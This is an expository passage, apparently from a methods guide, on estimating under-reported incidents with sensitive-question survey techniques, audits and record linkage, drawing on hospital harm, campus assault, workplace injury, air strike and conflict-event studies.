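If respondents are hiding something, an interviewer can ask in a way that keeps each person's answer secret. The San Jose report recommended testing one such method, randomised response, on victims of assault.

In a common version, the respondent rolls a die where the interviewer cannot see it. On a one, she must answer yes, and on a six, no. On any other number, she answers truthfully. A yes therefore reveals little about her, but the researcher can still work out the total. If p is the true share of people who would answer yes, then

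share answering yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × p

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people say yes. Then p = (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20 percent. The die protects privacy by adding random noise, so with these numbers the researcher needs about three times as many respondents as with a direct question to get an equally precise estimate. The method also fails if people refuse to say yes when the roll requires it.

In a list experiment, respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. A randomly chosen half sees a list of harmless items, and the other half sees the same list with the sensitive item added. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 percent of people have done the sensitive thing. An endorsement experiment is less direct. Researchers ask everyone for their opinion of something, but tell half of them that a controversial person or group supports it. The difference between the two halves'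 answers measures attitudes to the supporter.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, tested all three methods against an official vote count. They asked people how they had voted in Mississippi's 2011 anti-abortion referendum, both directly and with the indirect methods, and compared the estimates with the official result. Direct questions underestimated the vote against the measure. The indirect methods came closer, and randomised response and the endorsement experiment had the least bias.

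This shows that some people conceal a sensitive answer and that indirect questions can recover part of it. But the official result was only a total, so Rosenfeld and colleagues could not tell which respondents had misreported. People are also unlikely to forget a recent vote on a controversial measure, but they may forget a robbery, and an indirect question cannot recover what the respondent has forgotten. These methods also estimate how many people were affected, not how often, so they do not directly give a count of incidents.

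Concealment can also be less common than researchers fear. In *Measuring the Measurement Error* (2016), Blattman and co-authors checked the survey answers of men in Liberia by observing them closely, and found that the men had concealed fewer stigmatised acts than expected. Thornberry and Krohn describe how criminologists who first asked people about their own crimes in the 1940s were similarly surprised that many were willing to answer. Close observation can miss acts too, because a man who hides a theft from an interviewer may also hide it from someone who spends time with him. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the most shameful acts are always the most under-reported, or to correct a survey of one group with a concealment rate from another.

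### Victims who never went to the police

The main limit of a reverse record check is that police files include only incidents the police learned about. According to the victim surveys that Skogan reviewed, the police learned about roughly half of serious crimes. Those they didn't learn about tend to be less serious. Biderman pointed out that a victim who sees no use in doing anything about a crime has no later events, such as talking to an officer, to fix it in memory. Victims who kept an incident from the police may also want to keep it from a survey interviewer, although some people who distrust the police may be happy to talk to one.

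The San Jose rates are therefore probably too high for crime in general. Suppose 1,000 assaults take place and the police learn of half of them. Victims tell an interviewer about 48 percent of the assaults known to the police, as in San Jose, but only 30 percent of the others. The survey will find 390 assaults. A researcher who divides by 0.48 will estimate about 810, which is much closer to the true number than 390 but still almost a fifth too low.

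Researchers cannot observe the 30 percent in this example from police files alone. Skogan suggests sampling households where police answered a call but wrote no report, and mentions a proposal to interview people victims had confided in. Hospital records can add injured people who never called the police, but they leave out everyone who did not need treatment.

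## Measuring what organisations leave out when they report on themselves

A hospital is less likely to lose track of an infection than a crime victim is to forget a robbery, because the infection is recorded in the patient's chart. The hospital's incident count may still omit the infection because staff did not report it or because the hospital withheld the report.

### What reporting costs and what silence costs

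An organisation that reports an incident may have to investigate it, compensate the victim and answer to a regulator. Its published total also goes up, so it looks worse than a competitor that reports nothing. If it says nothing, it avoids these costs unless someone finds out, and then it may face a fine and a scandal as well. An organisation that cared only about its own costs would report an incident when

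cost of reporting < P(discovery) × cost of being caught hiding it

If reporting an incident costs $300,000 and being caught hiding it costs $1 million, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, raising the fine by $50,000 would make almost no difference. This calculation does not include conscience or what the organisation can learn from an incident, which matters a good deal to a hospital that wants fewer infections.

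American universities have an especially weak incentive to report sexual assaults. The Clery Act of 1990 requires them to publish the number of certain crimes reported on or near campus, and the government can fine them for misreporting. But a sexual assault case can also lead to an investigation under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, which carries the risk of much larger fines. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention?* (2015), a summary of research by the law professor Corey Rayburn Yung, lists this risk among the possible reasons for undercounting, and adds that the employees who compile the figures may want to protect the university's reputation and their own careers.

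The damage to a university's reputation may be smaller than its administrators fear. Lindo, Marcotte and colleagues (*Any Press is Good Press?*, 2018) studied what happened after the government opened Title IX investigations into universities' handling of sexual assault. Applications and enrolment rose, among women as well as men, and donations did not detectably change. They think the most plausible explanation is that the publicity made more applicants think of the university. This does not show that honest reporting is harmless, since a news story about an investigation differs from a high number in a table of campus crime. Administrators also act on the damage they expect, whether or not it happens.

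### Hospitals: 40 reports for 293 events

Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must track harm to patients. They rely heavily on staff incident reports, which usually stay inside the hospital. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) wanted to know how much of the harm these reports captured, so it first compiled its own list of cases.

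The study took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients from the nearly one million who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was not present on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

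For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG sent hospitals descriptions of 302 events and asked whether any incident reporting system had captured them. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14 percent. With a sample this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They had reported two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. Minor injuries were more likely than severe ones to be missing from the workplace statistics that Azaroff and her co-authors reviewed, but forecasters can't assume that this holds everywhere.

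Whether staff reported an event depended more on its type than on its severity. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while an infection develops over days. Some administrators worried that this uneven reporting would lead hospitals to spend too much on preventing falls and too little on blood clots.

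The office asked administrators to explain each missing report.

| What happened to the event | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| **A reporting system captured it** | **14%** |
| **Staff did not see it as reportable** | **62%** |
| No perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
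| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Administrators gave no reason | 2% |
| **Staff usually report such events but did not this time** | **25%** |

*Percentages do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

These explanations come from administrators, who were judging what their staff had probably been thinking roughly two years earlier. An administrator may also prefer to say that a nurse was confused than that she kept quiet. Confusion is still plausible, because the office interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured at least one event, and none of those hospitals kept a list of the events staff had to report. They told staff to report anything that harmed or might have harmed a patient. For the 25 percent that staff would normally have reported, administrators suspected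 that people were short of time or thought a colleague would do it.

The 14 percent figure could be too low. Hospitals may have lost some reports, or withheld them for fear of being sued, and they could produce the full original form for only 19 of the 40 events they said they had captured. The figure could also be too high, because the charts are not a fully independent record. Hospital staff wrote the charts that outside doctors judged, so an event nobody wrote down would be missing from both the chart and the incident system.

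The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, reports that reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients and that hospitals responded about 266 of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49 percent of those 266 events, and the office could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent. Hospitals had definitely captured 94, or 35 percent, so the true share captured lies between 35 and 51 percent.

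Hospitals probably know about more of the harm than they used to, but the increase from 14 percent does not show that nurses and doctors are reporting more of it. The inspector general's office says the figures suggest a large improvement, but it asked a broader question in the second study, about "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". Hospitals had found 54 percent of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40 percent through real-time monitoring of patients. The office had also accepted some specialised logs in the first study, such as those for infections, so the two measures overlap.

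The reasons for missing events had not changed much. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists them. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, often because the event was a known complication of the treatment. They could not distinguish 20 percent from the patient's underlying illness. About a sixth were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Only 8 percent were events that staff said their systems should have caught.

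Some people in the industry blame the inspector general's definition. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, a commentary on the chart review behind the 2025 study, objects to calling every event "harm". It also objects that the reviewers looked at less than 0.1% of admissions, but this objection is weak because a random sample's precision depends mainly on the number of patients in it, not on their share of all patients.

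The reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43 percent of the events, and a hospital looking for its own mistakes can reasonably leave out unavoidable side effects. But a count that leaves them out does not show how many patients were harmed by their care, and it cannot be used to compare hospitals if each decides for itself what to leave out. Teaching hospitals missed 62 percent of events and other hospitals 46 percent, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. The inspector general suggested that this might be because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

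Even when hospitals captured an event, they often did not report it to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals reported five. They reported four of the nine infections that had to go to a federal tracking network, although hospitals can lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments for failing to report these routinely. They reported one of the eight events that had to go to a state, and two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death.

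These hospitals knew about the events, but that does not prove they hid them. One did not report an intestinal infection because its staff thought the patient had it on arrival, but the reviewers concluded that it developed more than three days later. Others did not know whether they had sent a report, and the inspector general counted those events as unreported. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 cases.

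The federal agencies responsible for hospital safety agreed in 2012 to draw up a list of reportable events, and in 2025 to work on a common definition of harm. The Medicare agency took no position on a recommendation that hospital inspectors should prioritise the rules on tracking harm, and the inspector general closed that recommendation in November 2025 although the agency had not carried it out. Hospital accreditors said in 2012 that they looked at how hospitals used their incident data but seldom at how they collected it. An inspector who works this way would see that a hospital had investigated a fall well, but would have no reason to ask about catheter infections missing from the data.

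### Employers: the injury survey and compensation claims

Injured workers leave a separate record when they claim workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. An insurer or state agency decides the claim, so the employer does not control the record, although it may discourage workers from filing one. Researchers can link these claims to the injuries the same employers reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey.

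In *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008), Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff compared an employer survey of injuries with workers' compensation claims in six states. Each source included injuries missing from the other, so treating the claims as the true total would have understated the number of injuries.

In a 2014 study in Washington State, Sara Wuellner and David Bonauto investigated why employers leave out injuries. They compared how businesses kept their injury records with the compensation claims missing from their survey returns. Many businesses did not follow the federal record-keeping rules. An employer who misunderstands those rules will submit an incomplete count without meaning to hide anything.

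The Bureau of Labor Statistics has responded that part of the gap comes from definitions and timing. The detailed survey records used in such comparisons covered injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Most compensation systems do not replace wages until the worker has been off for several days, but they may pay for permanent damage, such as hearing loss, that never caused a missed day. Employers also complete the survey early in the following year, so it cannot include injuries discovered later.

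The two explanations require different corrections. In a hypothetical study, researchers find 600 of 1,000 claims in the survey. Of the other 400, 60 involved no missed day and 100 arrived after the survey closed. To judge the employers, the researchers should remove both groups, because the 60 do not belong in the count and the employers could not have reported the 100 in time. That gives a match rate of 600 out of 840, or 71 percent. To judge the national total, they should remove only the 60, because the 100 do belong in the count. That gives 600 out of 940, or 64 percent. Either way, a large gap remains in this example. The real gap varies with the state and the method, which is one reason published estimates differ so widely.

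### Universities: what happened during an audit

An audit can reveal that incidents are missing from an organisation's reports even when there is no independent record to compare them with. If a university reports more incidents during an audit, but the number taking place has not risen, it was leaving some out before the audit.

Yung applied this test in *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), using figures from 2001 to 2012 for universities with at least 10,000 students. The Department of Education had audited 31 of them for compliance with the Clery Act. Reported sexual assaults were about 44 percent higher during the audits than before them. Afterwards, they fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the earlier one. Universities that had paid fines "seemed to behave the same as schools that weren't fined", Yung told the American Psychological Association (2015).

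If a university reports 100 assaults in a normal year and 144 under audit, a rise of 44 percent, it normally leaves out 44 of 144, or about 31 percent. The headline of a press release from Yung's university, *Professor* (University of Kansas, 2015), put the underreporting at "as much as 44 percent", which is the rise rather than the share left out.

Reports might also have risen because students had heard about the audit. Yung thinks this is unlikely, because audits attracted little attention. Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story* cites his search of a large news database, which found only 17 reports on audits before 2009. Pennsylvania State University is an exception, because victims there very likely knew about the investigation. It followed the exposure of Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach who had sexually abused children, and the university's reported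 rate rose 14-fold while it was under way. With only 31 universities, one case like this can noticeably affect an average.

The actual number of assaults might also have gone up. The department often opens an audit after a complaint or a widely reported crime, so it may tend to pick bad years. The figures would then fall afterwards even if no one hid anything. Yung has some evidence against this. Police figures for sexual assault in the surrounding areas did not show a similar rise, and reports of robbery, burglary and aggravated assault on campus rose by only about 10 percent, which could have been chance. But neither comparison rules out a bad year for sexual assault on campus.

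Finally, staff under audit may include doubtful cases that they would normally, and perhaps correctly, leave out. Undercounting still seems the most likely main cause, since it explains why the figures rose for the crime that universities have most reason to play down and why they fell again when the auditors left. The 44 percent is a rough figure, and it applies to large universities that the government chose to audit.

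The audit figures are also far from a full count. They include only assaults that someone reported to the university, and the law leaves out some of those. The Center for Public Integrity's *Sexual Assault on Campus* describes a victim support office at the University of Colorado at Boulder that recorded 42 sexual assaults in one year. None of them appeared in the university's official figures, which averaged 14 sexual offences a year from 2002 to 2006. The office's counsellors had a confidentiality exemption, so they did not pass cases to the campus police, and an auditor who found the 42 cases would not have reported their omission as a violation.

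A total of zero is also hard to interpret. *An Underreported Problem*, an analysis by AAUW, which campaigns for women's equality, found that 89 percent of colleges reported no rapes for 2016. At a small college without dormitories, that may be correct. At a large residential university, it more likely means that students do not trust the reporting system or that the university is not counting properly. Lindo and colleagues point out that a high figure may reflect students' willingness to come forward. A parent who chooses the university with the lowest number could therefore be choosing the one that handles reports worst.

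### Air strikes: visiting the sites

The US-led coalition that fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria reported that about one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq had killed civilians. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked this claim on the ground and published their findings in *The Uncounted* (2017).

Investigators visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State had lost control of each area. They interviewed survivors and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and compared the damage with satellite images. In three areas, they tried to identify every strike, 103 in all, and gave the coordinates to analysts at the US-led coalition. They concluded that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

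Including every strike they could find in an area was important because, if they had visited only places where people said civilians had died, they would have found a high rate no matter how careful the coalition had been.

An organisation can record an event and miss the harm it caused. In September 2015, a coalition strike in Mosul hit the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing the brother and Razzo's wife, daughter and nephew. The coalition believed it had hit a car bomb factory and posted a video of the strike online. It recorded the time, place and target, but not that a family lived there.

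The coalition said it was running one of the most precise air campaigns in history. Stephen Townsend, the American general who commanded it until September 2017, argued that month in *Foreign Policy* that reports of civilian casualties were "vastly inflated" and that outside groups often relied on claims without enough detail to verify. That is a fair criticism of some casualty lists compiled from social media, but it applies less to reporters who went to the site and supplied coordinates. The coalition usually assessed allegations using its own logs and video, without interviewing survivors, so it could reject a true report because its own records were incomplete.

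The one-in-five rate should not be applied to all of the coalition's more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, because the sample covered three populated areas under Islamic State control and many strikes hit targets elsewhere, some of them far from any homes. But even if half of all strikes hit empty ground and the rest were like those in the sample, the overall rate would be one in ten, still about 16 times the coalition's figure. Witnesses may also have described a fighter as a civilian, or blamed the coalition for an Iraqi strike. The coalition could record several bombs dropped in one place as a single strike, which makes the two rates harder to compare. These problems could change the rate considerably, but they would have to affect nearly every civilian death in the sample to bring it down to the coalition's figure.

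### Undetected, not classed as reportable, or withheld

The remedy for an unreported incident depends on whether the organisation failed to detect it, did not class it as reportable, or knew about it and withheld it. Comparing the organisation's reports with independent records cannot show which of these happened, so the researcher has to find out what the organisation knew.

If nobody in the organisation knew about an incident, someone has to look for it. Hospitals can review a random sample of charts each month instead of waiting for a nurse to file a report, and a military force can send investigators to interview survivors. Fines for high incident counts would discourage organisations from looking, because those that look harder will find more incidents and be fined for them.

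Staff sometimes see an event but do not think it is reportable, which seems to explain most of the missing hospital reports. This is the likely cause if staff who read descriptions of the missing events say they would not report them. A clearer definition would help, along with a list of reportable events with examples. Staff could also report every event that meets a simple description, such as any infection that begins after admission, and leave the classification to analysts, as respondents in the crime survey do.

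Events that staff recognised and would normally report, but did not, are harder to classify. A nurse who assumes that a colleague has filed the report is not trying to hide the event. Making one person responsible for each report, or having the patient record system start the report automatically, would help her more than a threat of punishment.

Deliberate withholding is the hardest to prove. An organisation that recorded an incident internally but never reported it to the regulator knew about the incident, but may have misread the rules. Reports that rise during an audit and fall afterwards are stronger evidence of a motive. The formula for the cost of silence suggests two remedies. Regulators can raise the expected cost of hiding an incident with more frequent audits and fines that exceed what the organisation saves by staying silent. They can also make reporting less risky. US federal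 law, for example, keeps confidential what hospitals tell patient safety organisations, which analyse incidents and advise on preventing them. Confidential reports help hospitals learn, but they do little to improve a public count unless someone publishes the totals.

Audits could also measure the undercount much better than they do now. The Department of Education could choose universities at random and re-examine a year they had already reported. This would give two counts of the same incidents, so a real rise in assaults could not explain the difference. Because the choice was random, the result would also apply to universities that were not audited. The method would suit any organisation that holds most of the evidence about itself, such as a police force after deaths in custody or an AI developer, as long as the auditors can see the underlying records and not just the reports drawn from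 them.

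## Choosing independent records and matching them to the reports

Police forces, hospitals and newspapers learn about incidents in different ways, so their records omit different incidents. A researcher checking self-reports therefore has to choose a record carefully and then match its entries to the reports, which is difficult when neither includes names.

### Police files

A crime usually enters police files because a victim or witness reports it and an officer writes it up. *Tracking Violent Crime with Ambulance Data* (Sutherland, Strang and colleagues, 2021) used 132,317 records of violent crime that police in the English West Midlands made between 2012 and 2015. Each record had exact coordinates, a date, an approximate start and end time, and one of more than 230 types of offence.

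Police files leave out crimes that nobody reports and those that officers do not write up. The recorded time of a crime can also be wrong. In the West Midlands records, crimes cluster around lunchtime, mid-afternoon and midnight. Some of this clustering may be real, since schools finish at about three and pubs close late in the evening. But ambulance calls in the same cities follow a much smoother pattern, so Sutherland and colleagues suspect that the police often fail to record when an incident happened.

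Police files work best for crimes that victims have a practical reason to report, such as a car theft they want to claim on insurance. They are also useful for establishing where crimes happen and their legal classification. They work badly for violence within families, and they are not an independent record of what police officers themselves did.

### Ambulance and hospital records

An ambulance record begins with an emergency call. In the West Midlands, the dispatch system logs the time and postcode automatically, and paramedics fill in a form about the patient. The record can therefore include a stabbing that the victim would never have reported to the police. It leaves out threats, failed attempts, minor injuries and people who get to hospital on their own.

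Hospital emergency departments treat many of the people who never call an ambulance, but their records are harder to match. The West Midlands hospitals relied on what patients said about the attack. Staff recorded the day of the week it happened but not the date, although some patients came in several days later. More than a quarter of the records had no location. Fewer than 5 percent of the 9,083 hospital records matched a police record, and Sutherland and colleagues left the hospital data out of their final results. When records are this vague, a low match rate is poor evidence of how much crime the police missed.

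The ambulance data were better. For each call-out, the researchers looked for a police record of a violent crime within three hours before or after. They tried several rules for how close the two locations had to be.

| Where the police record had to be | Ambulance incidents with a match |
|---|---|
| Same postcode (about 15 addresses) | 10.2% |
| Same 30-metre square | 9.5% |
| Same 100-metre square | 24.3% |
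| Same 200-metre square | 34.0% |

The paper's headline result, that about 90 percent of ambulance cases had no match in the police data, comes from the postcode rule. RAND's *Using Ambulance Data to Understand Violent Crime*, a web page about the same project, gives the share as more than two-thirds, which is consistent with the result from the 200-metre rule.

Neither figure shows how much violence the police did not know about, because about 55 percent of the ambulance calls came from the police. If officers had recorded a violent crime every time they called an ambulance, and the matching had been perfect, at least 55 percent of the ambulance incidents would have had a match. Police staff suggested that some of the patients had been hurt while resisting arrest or had fallen ill in custody. Custody cannot explain many of the missing matches, since only 6 percent of the police calls came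 from a postcode with a police station.

Some pairs probably failed to match because the two services recorded different locations. The researchers listed the ten postcodes where ambulance records most outnumbered police records, and more than half of them had police stations. A man punched outside a bar may walk to a police station to report it. If an ambulance collects him there, the ambulance service records the station as the location, while the police record the bar.

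Other British studies also found violence missing from police records. Sutherland and colleagues cite a study in Peterborough, where police data included 62 percent of ambulance calls, and one in Lanarkshire, where police data lacked 49 percent of the violent injuries seen in emergency departments. In the Thames Valley, *Overcoming unreported violence using place based ambulance data* found that police were unaware of the location of nearly eight in ten assaults, though the share was smaller for severe ones. Okode and Breetzke (2025) point out that most research of this kind comes from rich countries. An ambulance log will be much less complete in a city where few people can get an ambulance.

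Sutherland and colleagues estimate that medical data could add 15 to 20 percent to the number of violent offences in police files. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the unmatched call-outs must be crimes that the police recorded under a different time or place. Even so, health records are the best check on violence that causes serious injury, especially when victims distrust the police.

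### Press reports

An incident reaches the press if a reporter hears about it, can find out what happened, and has an editor who wants the story. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023), Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues interviewed journalists about what they leave out. One said an attack is much less likely to be reported if nobody dies. Another said attacks on the security forces in Burkina Faso had become so regular that they no longer made international headlines. A count from press reports could therefore stay flat or fall while violence increases.

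Researchers who search only news articles can miss events that were covered in photos or video. Over one month, Shaver and colleagues tracked the Associated Press news agency's plans for covering 65 protests and similar events. The agency planned photos or video but no article for 25 of them, so a search of articles alone would have missed 38 percent of the events.

Reporters also need someone to tell them what happened. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared a US military database of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news reports. Attacks in areas with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

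Uneven press reporting can make phones appear to cause violence. Suppose 100 attacks take place in an area with phone coverage and 100 in an area without it, and the press reports 60 of the attacks in the area with coverage and 30 in the other. The press data then show twice as many attacks in the area with coverage. Weidmann found more insurgent violence in areas with phone coverage when he used press reports, but the effect disappeared in the military data. For the same reason, a press count may rise as phone networks spread even if the number of attacks does not.

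Weidmann also proposed a test for researchers who have no military database. A bombing that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phones, so an effect that comes only from reporting should shrink as events get deadlier. He applied the test to Hollenbach and Pierskalla's earlier study of phones and violence in Africa and found that the effect did shrink. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied with versions of the test that ordered the events differently and found no sign of reporting bias. The African result remains in dispute, but their reply does not affect the Afghan comparison, which used a separate record of the attacks.

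Deadlier events were also more likely to reach the press in Iraq. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from leaked US military logs and looked for each one in Iraq Body Count, a public list of civilian deaths compiled mainly from press reports. They found likely matches for 23.8 percent of the incidents. The share was 17.4 percent for killings of one person and 94.1 percent for events with 20 or more dead.

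An estimated 46 percent of the deaths in the sample were already on the list, because the large events account for so many of the victims. A forecaster would need the match rate for incidents to estimate the number of attacks, and the match rate for deaths to estimate the death toll. For either estimate, it would be better to correct small and large events separately.

Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) describes the organisation's own comparison with the same logs. It also found that the press covered nearly all large events, but it differed on small incidents, finding about 73 percent of the deaths in those that killed one or two people. Most of this difference comes from how the two teams matched the records.

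Politics also affects coverage. *Filtering revolution*, a study of newspaper reports on the Libyan civil war, argues that outlets in democracies favour large, dramatic and novel events, while those in other countries also have to consider what their government will tolerate. Combining outlets from several countries can help because they are less likely to leave out the same events.

Press reports are most useful for deadly or unusual events, and for those the authorities would rather hide. They are less useful for exact details. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann compared 1,077 Afghan events that appeared in both the press data and the military database. The press data placed only about half of them within 15 kilometres of the military location. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half of the cases, and the press did not systematically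 give higher or lower figures than the military.

Military logs also have gaps, even though researchers often use them to check press reports. Iraq Body Count had evidence of at least 1,226 civilian deaths in two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004. The logs classify almost 800 of the dead there as enemies and at most a few as civilians.

### Testing whether a record is independent

To check a chemical company's count of last year's fires, for example, the researcher should ask who made each type of entry in a record, whose account it was based on, and whether it would exist if the company had stayed silent.

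| Entry about a fire | Who made it | From whose account | Would it exist if the company had stayed silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News item drawn from the company's press release | Reporter | The company | No |
| Regulator's file opened after the company notified it | Inspector | The company | No |
| Fire brigade log after a neighbour's call | Dispatcher | The neighbour | Yes |
| Hospital record of a burned worker | Hospital staff | The worker | Yes, if the worker could seek care freely |

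A news item that exists only because of the respondent's own press release is not an independent record, even if a journalist wrote it and an outside newspaper published it. Including such items makes the respondent look more honest than it is. Suppose the press reported 50 fires at a company, 20 of them only because of the company's own press releases. The company's count includes those 20 and 10 of the other 30. The match rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, but only 10 out of 30, or 33 percent, among the fires that the press learned of independently.

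A record that fails can still be useful for a narrower question. The San Jose check, for example, used police files to test whether victims known to the police would mention the crime to an interviewer.

The test also applies when two outside records serve as checks on each other. More than half of the West Midlands ambulance calls came from the police, so the ambulance log is not an independent check on what the police knew. Two newspapers may not be independent either, because journalists follow up one another's stories.

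Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model a government that decides whether to admit killing civilians when an outside group might investigate. The prospect of an independent investigation can change what the government discloses. Its admissions in places investigators can reach would then be a poor guide to what it discloses in places they cannot.

Even a record that passes all three questions may contain mostly large incidents that the respondent would find hard to hide. The match rate will then be higher than the reporting rate for incidents in general.

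### Preparing and comparing the two lists

Record linkage starts with cleaning the lists so that their entries are comparable. Sutherland and colleagues converted between postcodes and coordinates, reduced 231 offence categories to 79 and removed duplicates. Cleaning can also mean reading the text of each entry. Iraq Body Count found deaths mentioned in the written summaries of many military logs that had a zero in the deaths column.

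The next step, called blocking, is to rule out pairs that have almost no chance of matching. Comparing each of the 36,639 ambulance incidents with each of the 132,317 police records would mean checking nearly five billion pairs, so a researcher might compare only incidents from the same week, or only those from the same district. Any true pair with a mistake in that field will then never be compared. A common remedy is to block twice, once by date and once by place, so that a pair with an error in one field can still be found through the other.

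The researcher then compares the remaining pairs field by field and has to decide what counts as agreement. Requiring dates to match exactly is often too strict. About a third of the matched West Midlands police records, over a thousand, fitted an ambulance incident only when the researchers allowed the dates to differ by a day. In 80 percent of these, the police date was later, as might happen when a fight starts just before midnight.

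### Weighing the evidence for a match

Agreement on an exact date is stronger evidence than agreement on whether anyone died, because different incidents seldom share a date. In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for turning this idea into a score. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees if the two entries describe the same incident.
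- u is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different incidents.

A field that agrees adds log<sub>2</sub>(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log<sub>2</sub>((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithms are base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is a match.

Suppose village leaders in a province report 60 attacks over a year, and newspapers report 50. The province has 20 districts with about the same number of attacks. Dates agree if they are no more than one day apart, so two unrelated attacks have about 3 chances in 365 of agreeing, or 0.0082. One pair of entries agrees on the date, the district and the number of casualties:

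| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.9 | 0.0082 | 109.8 | 6.8 |
| District | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 4.2 |
| Casualties | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | | **about 7,300** | **12.8** |

A score of 12.8 means this pattern of agreement is about 7,300 times as likely for a true match as for two different attacks. The odds that the pair is a match also depend on the prior odds, meaning the odds before looking at the fields. The two lists form 60 × 50 = 3,000 possible pairs. If 30 attacks are on both lists, 30 of those pairs are true matches and 2,970 are not, so the prior odds are 1 to 99.

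odds of a match = (1/99) × 7,300 ≈ 74 to 1

That is a probability of about 98.7 percent. In practice, the researcher does not know in advance that there are 30 true matches and has to start with an estimate. If there were only 10 true matches, the odds would fall to about 24 to 1.

The same numbers show why it would be a mistake to accept only pairs that agree on everything.

| Pattern | Score | Probability of a match | True pairs expected | False pairs expected |
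|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 12.8 | 98.7% | 18.0 | 0.2 |
| Only casualties differ | 9.6 | 89% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Only district differs | 4.3 | 17% | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Only date differs | 2.7 | 6% | 2.0 | 29.5 |

Only 18 of the 30 true pairs agree on all three fields. Accepting pairs with different casualty figures would add nearly eight true matches and about one false one. Accepting pairs with different dates would add two true matches and almost 30 false ones.

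Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two cut-off scores. The researcher accepts pairs that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and has a person review those in between. For pairs that differ only on casualties or district, the reviewer might read the full entries and look for details such as the name of a bridge or the type of bomb. Ideally, the reviewer does not know which result the researcher hopes for. Two people can review the same pairs separately and calculate kappa, as with incident definitions.

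Adding the weights assumes that, once we know whether two entries describe the same attack, agreement on one field doesn't change the chance of agreement on another. This assumption often fails in conflicts. During an offensive, one district may have several attacks within days, so two different attacks in the same district are unusually likely to have nearby dates. If the chance of nearby dates is 0.05 instead of 0.0082, the odds of a match for the pair that agrees on every field drop from 74:1 to about 12:1.

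The value of u can also be wrong if most incidents happen in a few places. If one district has half the attacks and the other 19 share the rest equally, two unrelated attacks have about a 26 percent chance of being in the same district, not 5 percent. Agreement on the district is then worth 1.9 points on average instead of 4.2. The weight should be lower still when both attacks are in the busy district and higher when both are in a quiet one.

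Researchers can estimate u by comparing random pairs from the two lists, since nearly all of them describe different incidents. To estimate m, they need pairs they know to be true matches. Weidmann's Afghan comparison suggests that 0.7 may be too high for casualties, since the two sources agreed only about half the time. The real share could be lower still, because matches with very different details are the hardest to recognise.

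### How linkage errors change the match rate

If the researcher finds all 30 true matches among the 50 newspaper reports, the match rate is 60 percent. If the researcher misses six of them, the rate falls to 48 percent, and the village leaders appear to have left out six attacks that they did report. Six false matches on top of the 30 true ones would raise the rate to 72 percent. When both kinds of error occur, they can cancel out in the match rate. Missed matches also raise estimates of the total number of incidents, because they make the lists appear to overlap less than they do.

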